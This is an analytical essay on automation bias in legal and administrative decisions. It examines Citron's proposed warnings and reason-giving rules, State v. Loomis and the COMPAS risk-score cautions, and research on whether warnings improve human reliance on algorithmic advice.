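# Warnings and reason-giving requirements for people who decide with AI advice

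## Automation bias and the two rules proposed against it

In many courts and public agencies, the person who decides a case now sees a computer's answer first. A judge setting bail has a risk score in the file, a caseworker has a proposed benefit amount, and a detective has a ranked list of faces that resemble a suspect. The law mostly leaves the decision with these people so that they can catch the computer's mistakes, but people tend to accept the computer's answer. Two safeguards against this tendency recur in court rulings, statutes and agency practice. One is to warn the person about the tool's limits, and the other is to require the person to give reasons for each decision the tool influenced.

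*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) illustrates such a decision with a hypothetical food-stamp case based on Colorado's real benefits computer system. A sixty-year-old woman tells an eligibility worker that she lost her apartment, stayed with her sister for two weeks, and now lives on the street. Federal law treats people as homeless even during a temporary stay of up to 90 days in someone else's home, and homeless applicants can get income deductions that raise their food stamps. The worker picks a living situation from a list on the screen and answers whether the woman is a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy called for. The worker then adopts the program's finding that she is not homeless, along with the benefit amount it returns.

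That finding is advice, meaning any score, match, ranking or recommendation that a tool gives to a person who then decides. The worker is the decision-maker, the person with legal authority over the outcome. The worker made an error of commission by following advice that was wrong. If the program had never raised homelessness and the worker had therefore not thought to ask about it, that would have been an error of omission, which is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. Psychologists trace both errors to automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice too much weight and to neglect information that contradicts it. Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, defined it as using automation as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

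### Why people defer

Much of the early evidence came from aviation. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 undergraduates use a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a marker. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response, and on six others it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always accurate.

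Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and only one student followed none. But they still responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, averaging 88.67 against 83.68 for students without the aid, because it helped on the many events where it was right.

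Studies in medicine show a similar pattern. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students near the end of their degrees prescribed drugs in simulated cases. With correct computer alerts, students missed 38% to 47% fewer prescribing errors, depending on the difficulty of the case and whether they were interrupted. With incorrect support, they missed 25% to 33% more errors and accepted 52% to 66% of false alarms. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which a large language model swayed physicians' diagnostic reasoning even when it was wrong.

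Researchers offer several explanations for automation bias, which probably work together. The simplest is a mental shortcut in which people accept the advice instead of checking it, because checking takes effort and the advice is usually right. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. Some of their patients then took drugs they did not need.

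According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a tool's errors when the tool has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. It also suggests that clinicians may hand responsibility to the machine and stop feeling that finding errors is their job. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice by Raees and Papangelis (2026), adds another reason people miss errors, which is that they believe the system is better at the task than they are.

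A warning most obviously addresses that last explanation, but Skitka's experiment gives some reason to doubt that it is the main one. The aid was 94% reliable, both in announcing events and in giving correct directives. Students who used it estimated its reliability at about 81% and 82%, respectively. They underestimated the aid and still followed its wrong directives. These were undergraduates doing several things at once in a game-like task, and a hearing officer with an afternoon to review one file might behave differently. But if people defer because they are busy or because checking is tedious, lowering their opinion of the tool may not change their behavior much.

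### The failures behind Citron's proposal

Citron, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, wrote about what she called mixed systems, in which a program proposes an answer and a person finalizes it. Her main example was the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 after a 20-day pilot in a few counties. Programmers had to translate hundreds of eligibility rules into code, and by April 2007 they had put in more than 900 incorrect rules. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in any law. Another excluded pregnant women. The error rate in food-stamp decisions rose from about 2.93% before the launch to 7.42% a year after it, when the national rate was 5.48%.

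Other states had similar problems. A 2007 audit of the Texas system found wrong food-stamp determinations in four of six test cases. In California, according to a class action, a miscoded rule canceled Medicaid for more than 5,000 people because they had not gone through an annual review that neither federal nor state law required.

In all three states, eligibility workers reviewed the computer's answers and issued the final decisions. Citron concluded that mixed systems differed little in practice from fully automated ones, and she blamed automation bias.

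Her account supports that only in part. The evidence of bias that she cites comes mostly from engineering psychology, and nobody had observed Colorado caseworkers making decisions. Some of her details point to other causes. Colorado workers typed in fictitious data to get around errors they knew about, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. In Florida, the online application had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, and caseworkers could not override the omission. The Colorado program kept no record of which facts and rules had produced a decision, so even a suspicious worker had little to check. Some wrong decisions surely went through because workers trusted the screen, and a warning addresses only those. Others went through because workers could not see the mistake or had no way to fix it.

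The No Fly list also troubled Citron. A program compared travelers' names with a government database. When it found a match, an airline employee or a federal official decided whether to pass the name to the Terrorist Screening Center, whose officials then judged whether the traveler was a threat. More than half of the tens of thousands of matches that reached the Center between 2003 and January 2006 were misidentifications. An American Airlines pilot told a Senate committee of being detained about 80 times in one year.

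The government would not tell people whether they were on the list, and even the system's administrators could not reconstruct why it had matched a name. Citron argued that officials reviewing a match would lean toward endorsing it, and that the missing reasons made this worse. (The misidentification figure cuts both ways. Someone presumably had to recognize those errors in order to count them.)

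### The two rules

Her proposal focuses on a later stage, the hearing. A person who loses benefits can usually appeal to a hearing officer, who takes evidence and decides afresh. The appeal offers little protection if the hearing officer also presumes that the computer is right. The usual legal remedies do not address this presumption, because courts disqualify adjudicators for a personal or financial connection to a case, not for trusting computers. Replacing the officer would not help much if the next one also presumes that the computer is right.

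An expert witness could examine the program at the hearing, but this is expensive. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision, courts weigh the individual's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the government's costs, and Citron expected them to refuse the expense. She thought this would be a mistake, because once an expert finds a coding error and a programmer fixes it, every later case benefits at almost no extra cost. A court that looks at only one case counts the full expense but only a small part of the benefit. She wanted courts to change the calculation, but agencies could adopt her two rules for hearing officers without waiting for the courts.

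One rule would require agencies to warn hearing officers that automated systems are fallible and to train them explicitly about automation bias. As a precedent, Citron pointed to workshops that had taught federal judges enough scientific method to assess expert witnesses. The Wisconsin Supreme Court later required a written warning for judges who see risk scores at sentencing.

The other rule is a reasons requirement, a duty to state the grounds for an individual decision. Citron would require hearing officers to "explain, in detail, their reliance on an automated system's decision" and identify the computer-generated facts or legal findings they had used. These are reliance reasons, required when the decision-maker follows or uses the advice. A legislature could also require departure reasons when the decision-maker rejects the advice, which would instead encourage following it. Citron asked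 only for reliance reasons, based on a long-standing belief in administrative law that people decide more carefully when they have to explain themselves.

Besides the two rules, Citron proposed that every automated system produce an audit trail, a log of the facts and rules behind each small decision the program makes, with the names of the people who entered the facts. A hearing officer could then see that the program had classed the woman in Colorado as not homeless because of, say, a rule about staying with relatives, and could compare that rule with the statute. Citron also suggested entry fields in which officials would have to type their reasons and the weight they gave to each factor. She meant these for decisions that call for human discretion, where she worried about the official's own prejudice or whim. The same fields can also guard against automation bias, though an official who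 has learned to fill them in for one purpose may not give much thought to the other.

Citron drew legal support from the law on expert evidence. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to keep unreliable scientific testimony from juries. In *Kumho Tire* (1999), it extended that duty to testimony from engineers and other experts and upheld the exclusion of one such witness. Citron attributed both rulings to the difficulty juries have in rejecting evidence presented as science or engineering. If courts may keep such evidence from a jury altogether, she reasoned, agencies may surely take milder steps to counter officials' trust in computers. She compared her rules to cautionary instructions, in which a judge tells a jury how to treat a piece of evidence.

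The argument succeeds as a defense of the rules' legitimacy, but it gives no reason to think they will work. Excluding evidence protects a jury because the jury never hears it. Under a cautionary instruction, people still hear the evidence and have to discount it by the right amount, which automation bias makes difficult.

Citron also anticipated an objection based on *United States v. Morgan* (1941), where the Supreme Court declined to probe an administrator's state of mind. She answered that the two rules apply to every hearing officer, so no court has to ask what a particular officer was thinking. That seems right, but it also means that a court can check only whether an officer produced an explanation, not whether the officer really considered the evidence.

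The psychological evidence she relied on was weaker than her confident tone suggests. For the warning, she cited Skitka and colleagues' 2000 experiment as showing that trained people scrutinize automated suggestions more. In that experiment, training about automation bias reduced errors of commission, where people follow an aid's wrong advice, but had no measurable effect on errors of omission, where they overlook problems the aid doesn't flag. For the reasons requirement, she cited work claiming that operators who must explain their reliance show less bias, but in a cockpit study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on performance.

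### What has to happen for each rule to work

Both rules affect decisions only through a series of steps in someone's working day, and if any step fails, the outcome doesn't change.

A warning can help the hearing officer who gets the Colorado woman's appeal only if the officer reads it. The same notice is attached to every file, so nothing marks the cases where it matters. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing, describes a ward nurse who has seen dozens of false sepsis alarms and now dismisses the next one by reflex. A standing notice about a tool differs somewhat from an alarm about a patient, but repetition could easily lead officers to ignore it too.

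The officer also has to believe the warning. That would have been easy in Colorado in 2005, because newspapers often reported the system's failures. When a tool's errors are rare or hard to notice, the officer's own experience gives them reason to doubt the warning. The computer may have seemed right in dozens of appeals, and the officer will not have learned which of those it got wrong.

The next step, applying the warning to this case, looks like the hardest. "Automated systems make mistakes" is true of every file, so it doesn't help the officer tell which findings are wrong. The officer needs information that separates this finding from a sound one, such as the dates of the stay with the sister, the 90-day rule, and a log of the rule that the program applied. The Colorado officer would have had no such log. Even Skitka's students, who had accurate gauges on the same screen as the faulty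 advice and knew the gauges were accurate, followed most of the wrong directives.

Finally, the officer has to act, which requires the authority to overrule the computer and enough time to do it properly. The Florida caseworkers with the missing menu option could have completed every earlier step without changing the outcome.

A requirement to give reasons works only if the officer knows before deciding that an explanation will be due. An officer who learns this afterward has already settled on an answer and only needs to justify it. The expectation must also lead the officer back to the evidence, but it is easy to satisfy the requirement on paper without looking at the evidence again. "The system determined that the applicant does not meet the definition of homelessness" is a reason, and an officer can write it without opening the file. Lawyers call approval without examination of the case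 "rubber-stamping."

A supervisor, an appeal body or a court must therefore compare the stated reasons with the record often enough that officers expect it, and must send back explanations that merely repeat the advice. The woman could do some of this checking herself if she received the reasons and had help reading them.

Citron's version is also weak because the duty to explain arises only when an officer relies on the advice, and usually only the officer knows whether that happened. An officer who doesn't want to write the explanation can say that the decision was based on the whole file. The officer can also avoid the duty by rejecting the advice, which takes less effort than defending it but is a mistake whenever the advice was right.

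Both rules depend heavily on the audit trail. An officer who has been warned about automation bias can examine the trail, and a reviewer can check the officer's reasons against it. A lawmaker who adopts only the warning from Citron's proposal omits the record that officers need to act on the warning.

### Why fewer accepted recommendations can mean worse decisions

Judging a safeguard by whether officials accept the tool's advice less often can be misleading, as the following invented numbers illustrate.

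A tool advises on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 80 of them. An official accepts 95% of its advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. The official therefore decides 77 cases correctly, 76 by accepting right advice and one by rejecting wrong advice. That is three fewer than the tool would have got right alone, because four of the official's five rejections are of right advice.

Now a warning makes the official more skeptical of all the tool's advice, and acceptance drops to 75%. The official catches four more of the tool's errors but also rejects 16 more of its correct answers. A different safeguard leaves acceptance of right advice at 95% and cuts acceptance of wrong advice to 60%.

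| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 76 | 1 | 77 |
| Acceptance falls to 75% for all advice | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Acceptance falls to 60% for wrong advice only | 76 | 8 | 84 |

The warning in the second row has the worst result in the table. An agency that tracked only how often its officials overruled the computer would still prefer it, because overrides rose from 5 to 25 in every 100 cases, compared with a rise from 5 to 12 in the third row.

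Let *p* be the share of advice that is right. If a safeguard lowers acceptance of right advice by *x* percentage points and acceptance of wrong advice by *y* points, the share of correct decisions changes by (1 − *p*)*y* − *px* points. The safeguard therefore helps only if *y*/*x* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), a threshold that rises with the tool's accuracy. When the tool is right 80% of the time, the safeguard must lower acceptance of wrong advice by more than four points for every point it lowers acceptance of right advice. At 95%, it must do so by more than 19 points. A safeguard that lowers acceptance of right and wrong advice equally improves decisions only when the tool is wrong more often than it is right.

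*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows by similar reasoning that an acceptance rate determines only a range of possible results, and that this range is widest when the rate equals the tool's accuracy. In the example, an official who accepts exactly 80 recommendations could get all 100 cases right by rejecting the 20 bad ones, or only 60 right by rejecting 20 good ones.

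A safeguard should therefore increase selective reliance, meaning that the official accepts right advice more often than wrong advice. Researchers usually call this appropriate reliance. They call accepting wrong advice overreliance and rejecting right advice underreliance. The example treats these two mistakes as equally bad, but often they are not. A wrongful arrest and a missed suspect harm different people in different ways. A legislature may reasonably accept more of one to reduce the other, but it should say that it is doing so and count both.

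Studies have found underreliance as well as overreliance. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate, raising challenges instead of recommending an answer, consistently reduced overreliance and increased underreliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help failed to use correct help in 3.9% of their opportunities to do so, while AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The second figure rose above 10% when two AI models gave the same wrong answer. Question-answering teams differ greatly from a benefits office, but the result is evidence against assuming that deference is always the larger error.

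Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and counted seven in which the intervention had a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five in which it had a negative effect and six in which it had no explicit effect. The categories can overlap and the interventions differed widely, so these counts don't establish whether warnings or reason-giving requirements in particular work. They do show that a plausible way of helping people judge AI advice can easily have no effect or do harm.

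Automation bias is hard to measure outside a laboratory because an official who agrees with the computer may be deferring to it or may have reached the same answer independently. For that reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that the decision-maker follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise sorts cases by whether a person's initial decision was right, whether the advice was right, and whether the person switched. Sorting cases this way requires a record of what the official thought before seeing the advice, as well as the correct answer. Benefits offices and courts seldom have either. Experimenters get both by asking for a first answer and planting the errors in the advice themselves.

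## The written warning and the duty to explain in State v. Loomis

When a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis in August 2013, he had a computer-generated risk score in the file, and nobody had recorded what sentence he would have chosen without it. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote for the Wisconsin Supreme Court that the score did not make the sentence unlawful. She also required that in later cases judges get a written warning with the score and explain what else supports the sentence. These two conditions are a lot like Citron's two rules.

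### How the score entered the sentence

The case began with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse in February 2013. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car and charged him with five offenses, including recklessly endangering safety and possessing a firearm as a felon. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges but had them "read in", which meant the judge could still weigh them at sentencing.

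The state's Department of Corrections then prepared a presentence report and attached results from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a risk assessment tool from a private company, Northpointe. Loomis scored high on all three of its risk scales. The report also included a warning to the judge that it was "very important to remember" that the scores were not meant for deciding how severe a sentence should be or whether to incarcerate someone.

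The prosecutor nonetheless argued that the high scores were factors in choosing the sentence. Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment tools. He imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision, out of a maximum of seventeen and a half years.

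The file already contained a warning on exactly this point, but the judge still cited the score when he chose prison, perhaps because he had learned the opposite elsewhere. In *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), quoted the transcript of a later hearing, at which Horne said that judges "consistently get training to make decisions about prison incarceration versus community supervision" with COMPAS. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' training slides, *COMPAS*, however, list "In/Out Decision Tool" among the things that COMPAS is not. If judges were repeatedly trained as Horne described, a few lines in a report were unlikely to change what they did.

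### What a COMPAS score means

The version of COMPAS that Wisconsin uses most has 137 questions, according to *Responses to Study Committee's Questions*, a corrections official's memo to state legislators (Jackson, 2016). Staff answer some from criminal records and the rest from an interview and the person's own responses. The software then produces three risk bars, each on a scale from one to ten. They cover arrest for any new crime, arrest for a violent crime, and failure to appear in court. Loomis objected only to these bars, not to the separate scales for needs such as employment and substance abuse, which help staff choose programs.

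Each bar shows how the person ranks against a norm group, a large set of people who took the assessment earlier. A department spokesman told the journalist Bruce Murphy that the score reflects risk "relative to the overall population". An eight therefore does not mean an 80% chance of another arrest. Rosenberg complained that COMPAS did not say how many people in a high-risk group go on to reoffend, so a judge who reads "high" has to guess that number.

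What goes into the bars is also unclear. David Thompson, a forensic psychologist who testified for Loomis, said that the bars for general and violent reoffending used only current age, age at first offense and criminal history. Bradley, citing Northpointe's guide for practitioners, wrote that the scores came largely from criminal history, with limited use of factors such as substance abuse and criminal associates. Neither could say how much each factor counted, because Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret.

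The department's guidance says that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence, even with no violent offense on record. The department expects staff to disagree with an assessment like COMPAS in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool does not account for.

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of such tools with a statistic called the AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who was later rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not, counting ties as half. A coin flip gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The state cited a primer for courts that put COMPAS's AUC between 0.50 and 0.73 across several studies. The *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Needs Assessment Study*, from New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services,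 reported 0.71 for people on probation. COMPAS is therefore moderately good at sorting people into groups, but it can easily be wrong about any one person.

### What the court allowed and required

Loomis argued that the court's use of the score violated his right to due process because he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, his sentence was based on group statistics, and COMPAS took gender into account.

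The court rejected all three arguments. On accuracy, Bradley pointed out that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and their answers, including one that recorded twelve arrests, and he could have corrected any that were wrong. She accepted that a sentence might be unconstitutional if it rested decisively on group data, but found that this one did not. On gender, she held that including it made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on gender.

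(The gender argument may have had the effect backward. The state said that COMPAS compared men only with men. If that was the only use of gender, it would tend to lower men's rankings, since men reoffend more often than women and each man is up against a riskier group.)

The court then said that sentencing judges may use a score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and to set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score also cannot be "the determinative factor" in the decision about community supervision. Bradley reasoned that sentences serve purposes besides preventing the next crime. How likely someone is to reoffend has no bearing on how much punishment they deserve for a past crime.

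These lists are hard to follow together. For a person in Loomis's position, finding that community supervision would be unsafe means choosing prison. The diversion rule has the same problem, because if low scores keep some people out of prison, others go to prison partly because they lack a low score. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, told ProPublica that "all things being equal" a high score would make a person much less likely to avoid prison, whatever the court said about determinative factors.

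The opinion states the duty to explain in one sentence. A judge who considers a COMPAS score must also explain which other factors "independently support the sentence imposed". This combines a requirement to give reasons with an independent-grounds rule, which requires that evidence other than the advice support the decision.

Citron wanted officials to explain their reliance on the computer, but Loomis requires judges to explain only the other grounds for a sentence. A judge can comply without saying why the COMPAS score deserved any weight. Long before COMPAS, Wisconsin judges also had to explain their sentences by reference to the gravity of the offense, the offender's character and the need to protect the public. A judge who did that would usually have met the new duty already.

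The word "independently" is also hard to apply because some of Horne's other grounds overlapped with the contents of the COMPAS report. Those grounds included Loomis's criminal history and his record on supervision. The report's list of answers included how often Loomis had returned to custody while on parole (five or more times) and how often he had picked up a new charge or arrest on probation (four). Horne later said that the score had "reinforced" his assessment, but a score based largely on a person's record will usually match the assessment of a judge who has just read that record. Of Horne's grounds for refusing probation, the seriousness of the crime was the one most clearly separate from the score.

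### What a judge could do with the five cautions

The written advisement has to accompany every presentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment. Besides the limits on use, it should tell the judge that:

- Northpointe has invoked its proprietary rights to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data and can identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
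- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- COMPAS was developed for corrections staff, who make decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

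Bradley expected these cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. To do so, a judge needs something to apply to the defendant being sentenced, which only some of the cautions provide.

The caution about group data is probably the most useful. It gives the judge a reason to look for facts that the tool leaves out, such as a recent illness or a completed treatment program. A judge who sees a high violence score can also check whether the person has ever been violent. The caution about the tool's purpose is usable too, because a judge can follow it by using the score only for questions of treatment and supervision. But Horne had a version of that instruction in 2013.

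A judge who reads the caution that COMPAS's weights are secret can go through the 21 answers with the defendant and correct mistakes, but can examine nothing further. Not knowing the weights gives the judge no reason to think a particular score is too high or too low, so the judge can only trust all COMPAS scores a little less.

The caution about race is the most serious of the five and perhaps the hardest to act on. ProPublica had analyzed scores from Broward County, Florida, and reported that COMPAS wrongly labeled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. A Wisconsin judge who believes ProPublica's finding and is sentencing a Black defendant with a score of eight cannot tell from the advisement how large the distortion is or whether it exists in Wisconsin. Discounting the score because the defendant is Black would also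 come close to sentencing by race, which Wisconsin law forbids. The judge could disregard the score for every defendant, but that would be a decision about the tool more than about the case.

The caution about the national sample has a similar problem. Wisconsin offenders might reoffend more or less often than people with the same scores elsewhere, and until someone checks, a judge can't know which way to adjust the score.

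Most of the advisement lowers confidence in every score by an unstated amount. As the arithmetic in the previous section showed, general skepticism can make decisions worse when the advice is right more often than wrong. Researchers later ran an experiment to test whether these cautions change decisions at all.

### Two concurring opinions

Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority but would also have required judges to evaluate, on the record, the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the individual sentence. This requirement is much closer to Citron's reliance reasons. Under it, Horne would have had to explain why a tool designed for corrections staff was relevant to choosing between probation and prison, and why he trusted it in Loomis's case. An appeal court could then have assessed his reasoning about the score, and Loomis could have responded to it.

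She acknowledged that trial judges are busy. They also might not be able to do it well. At oral argument the justices repeatedly asked lawyers for both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had asked to file a brief explaining the tool, but the court refused without comment, over Abrahamson's dissent. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. Her own opinion illustrates the difficulty, because a footnote describes New York's AUC of 0.71 as "71% accuracy". That is a different measure, and a judge who took it literally would think that COMPAS was right about 71 of every 100 people. If a careful justice writing about the tool's accuracy can make this mistake, trial judges will make it too, but if they make it on the record, somebody can correct it.

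Chief Justice Patience Roggensack worried instead that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. She wrote that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not rely on it. In her account, considering a score means observing it and weighing it along with other factors, while relying on it means depending on it.

The distinction is difficult to apply to a close case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge chooses prison whenever the reasons for it add up to at least ten points. The offense counts for five, the criminal record for four and a high risk score for two, so the total is eleven and the person goes to prison. Without the risk score, the total would have been nine and the person would have got probation. The sentence therefore depended on the score, even though the judge only weighed it along with other factors, as Roggensack permits, and gave it the least weight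 of the three.

Judges who give a score some weight will sometimes rely on it, because any factor with some weight will sometimes change the outcome. If the score may never change the outcome, judges have no reason to look at it when they choose between prison and probation. The majority's word "determinative" is ambiguous in the same way, because the court did not say whether it meant that the score was the only real reason for the sentence or that it changed the outcome.

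### Whether the judge could know

The opinion is weakest where the court applies its new rules to Loomis's own sentence. The five cautions did not exist in 2013, so Horne had not seen them. Bradley answered that the cautions are partly meant to stop judges from giving scores too much weight, and that Horne had given Loomis's score "little or no weight".

Her main evidence was Horne's statement in January 2015, nearly seventeen months after the sentencing, that "the sentence would have been exactly the same" if the report had not mentioned COMPAS. By then he had heard Thompson testify about most of the points now in the cautions, including the unknown weights, the group data and the lack of validation in Wisconsin.

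Horne may well have been right. Loomis had a long record, and Horne did not believe his account of the shooting and treated the shooting as a serious aggravating factor. Many judges would have sent him to prison on those facts. Loomis's lawyer conceded at oral argument that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS.

Horne may have been right that the score made no difference, but to know this he would have had to compare his sentence with one from a hearing without the score, which never took place. He could not return to his view of the case before he read the score, and he had no note of what he thought then. He was also answering a challenge to his own sentence, and a different answer would have meant admitting an error and perhaps reopening the case. None of this suggests that he was dishonest, because people can sincerely report that advice made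 no difference to them without having any way to check.

Rosenberg had objected to Horne's statement in his 2015 brief, before the case reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court. He quoted *State v. Travis*, a 2013 decision in which that court said that a judge's "after-the-fact assertion of non-reliance" on inaccurate information does not settle whether the judge relied on it. He also quoted a passage saying that once a judge has relied on inaccurate information, other information that might have justified the sentence is irrelevant. "The egg cannot be unscrambled," he wrote. Bradley cited *Travis* for other points and did not discuss these passages. She could have answered that *Travis* concerned false information, whereas the court had just held that judges may lawfully consider a COMPAS score. That would have been a reason to let the sentence stand even if the score influenced it, but not a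 reason to believe that the score had no influence.

Yet Bradley concluded that the score was not determinative, partly "because" Horne had explained that independent factors supported it. This does not follow, because independent grounds show only that a judge could reasonably have reached the same sentence without the advice, not that this judge would have. In the invented example, the offense and the record are good grounds for prison, and a judge could describe them truthfully and at length, but without the score the person would have gone home.

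Wisconsin did not require either of two procedures that could give better evidence of how a COMPAS score affected a sentence. In the first, the judge would write down a provisional sentence before opening the COMPAS pages and then explain any change. The record would show roughly what the score had added, although a judge who has committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it even when the score is informative. In the second, another judge would later resentence the defendant from a file without the score. This would show whether the sentence is defensible without COMPAS, but not what the first judge would have done without it.

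### The case for the ruling

The court's decision to allow COMPAS is defensible because judges will estimate the risk of another crime whether or not they have a score, and nobody can validate a hunch or test it for racial disparities. Bradley noted that judges and corrections officers had often relied on intuition or habit to settle questions such as how long to supervise someone. A ban on COMPAS would have removed an influence that people can examine and left intuition and habit in place. It might also have sent some low-risk people to prison who could have stayed in the community.

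Due process is a minimum standard, so the court was deciding only whether the constitution forbade the use of risk scores at sentencing. Loomis had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge had relied on something improper. An appeal court cannot know what a judge was thinking, so it has to work from the transcript. On that view, a duty to state other grounds protects defendants from the worst case, in which a judge cites a risk score and has no other reason for prison. Slobogin doubted that judges could follow the instructions, but still called the opinion "one of the most sophisticated judicial treatments of risk assessment instruments to date".

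This is a good argument for letting judges see the scores, but a much weaker one that the warning and the duty to explain will make them use the scores well. The worst case is also rare, because almost every defendant at a sentencing hearing has committed an offense serious enough to mention.

### After 2016

Bradley wrote that the advisement should be "regularly updated" as the evidence changed, and that the caution about validation should be removed or explained once Wisconsin had done a study. She set no date for these changes and did not say who should make them.

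Part of that caution was already out of date for new assessments when she wrote it. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), a staff notice from January, announced that new adult assessments would use Wisconsin norm groups from January 25, almost six months before the ruling. The national groups had drawn on six other states. For the most common assessments, the new groups drew on 76,776 Wisconsin assessments, with men and women in separate groups. The change did not apply to people already assessed, so the caution was correct for Loomis, but a judge reading it beside a new report in late 2016 would have been misled about the comparison group.

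The rest of the caution still held, because norming changes whom a person is ranked against, while validation checks whether people with higher scores reoffend more often. An eight on the new scale means that a person ranks high among Wisconsin offenders, but the ranking could still predict very little.

A reader of the department's own statements could easily have confused the two. Six weeks after the ruling, Jackson told legislators that COMPAS "has been validated both internally and externally", but did not mention the court's finding that Wisconsin had no such study. It is unclear whether anyone later corrected the advisement.

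*Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* illustrates the caution about monitoring. Researchers had validated COMPAS at this New Mexico jail in 2020, then tested it again because detention policies had changed, a larger share of bookings were for felonies, and the pandemic had disrupted the jail. They were studying misconduct in custody, not sentencing, but a sentencing tool faces the same kinds of change.

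In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal, which left the Wisconsin rule in place. The vendor, equivant, took the ruling as good news. In its announcement, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, it said the state could continue to use COMPAS "to aid judges with sentencing decisions", and it also quoted the condition about limitations and cautions.

There is little evidence of how trial judges have applied the rule. Loudermilk Bhatia (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, an undergraduate thesis using Wisconsin corrections data, found that people with higher COMPAS risk levels returned to prison more often but did not, on average, get longer sentences. She concluded that judges depart from the tool's risk levels. Judges may be obeying the ban on using scores to set severity, or sentence length may mostly follow the seriousness of the crime, as it did before COMPAS. The finding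 on sentence length also doesn't cover people who got probation, and the choice between probation and prison was the one at issue for Loomis. Loudermilk Bhatia recommended, among other measures, a rigorous external validation study and protocols encouraging judges to explain their decisions. The court had asked for both an explanation and an updated warning eight years earlier.

Other states' rules varied at the time of the ruling. In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court had set similar limits, holding that risk scores could not count as aggravating or mitigating circumstances or determine the length of a sentence, but could help a judge decide how the offender would serve it. Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider the results of a risk and needs assessment, and Washington required them to consider risk reports when available. West Virginia let each judge decide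 whether to use them. A Wisconsin judge can satisfy the duty to explain most easily by ignoring the score, which a judge who is required to consider it cannot do.

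## Experiments on whether warnings change decisions

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ordered its cautions without citing any test of whether such warnings work. Five years later, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested them on 878 Americans who had jury experience. The cautions changed how likely participants thought defendants were to reoffend and how confident they felt, but not whether they would grant bail. Much stronger warnings made participants follow the machine less, but the drop was largest where the machine was closer to the truth.

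### How much predictions move people to begin with

A warning can reduce deference to AI advice only if people defer to it in the first place. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, measured how much predictions change people's judgments in three studies with online workers. In the first, participants read short descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, which listed sex, age, charge and criminal record. They said whether they thought each defendant would commit another crime within two years and how confident they were. Then they saw a computer's yes-or-no prediction, with their earlier answer still in view, and answered again.

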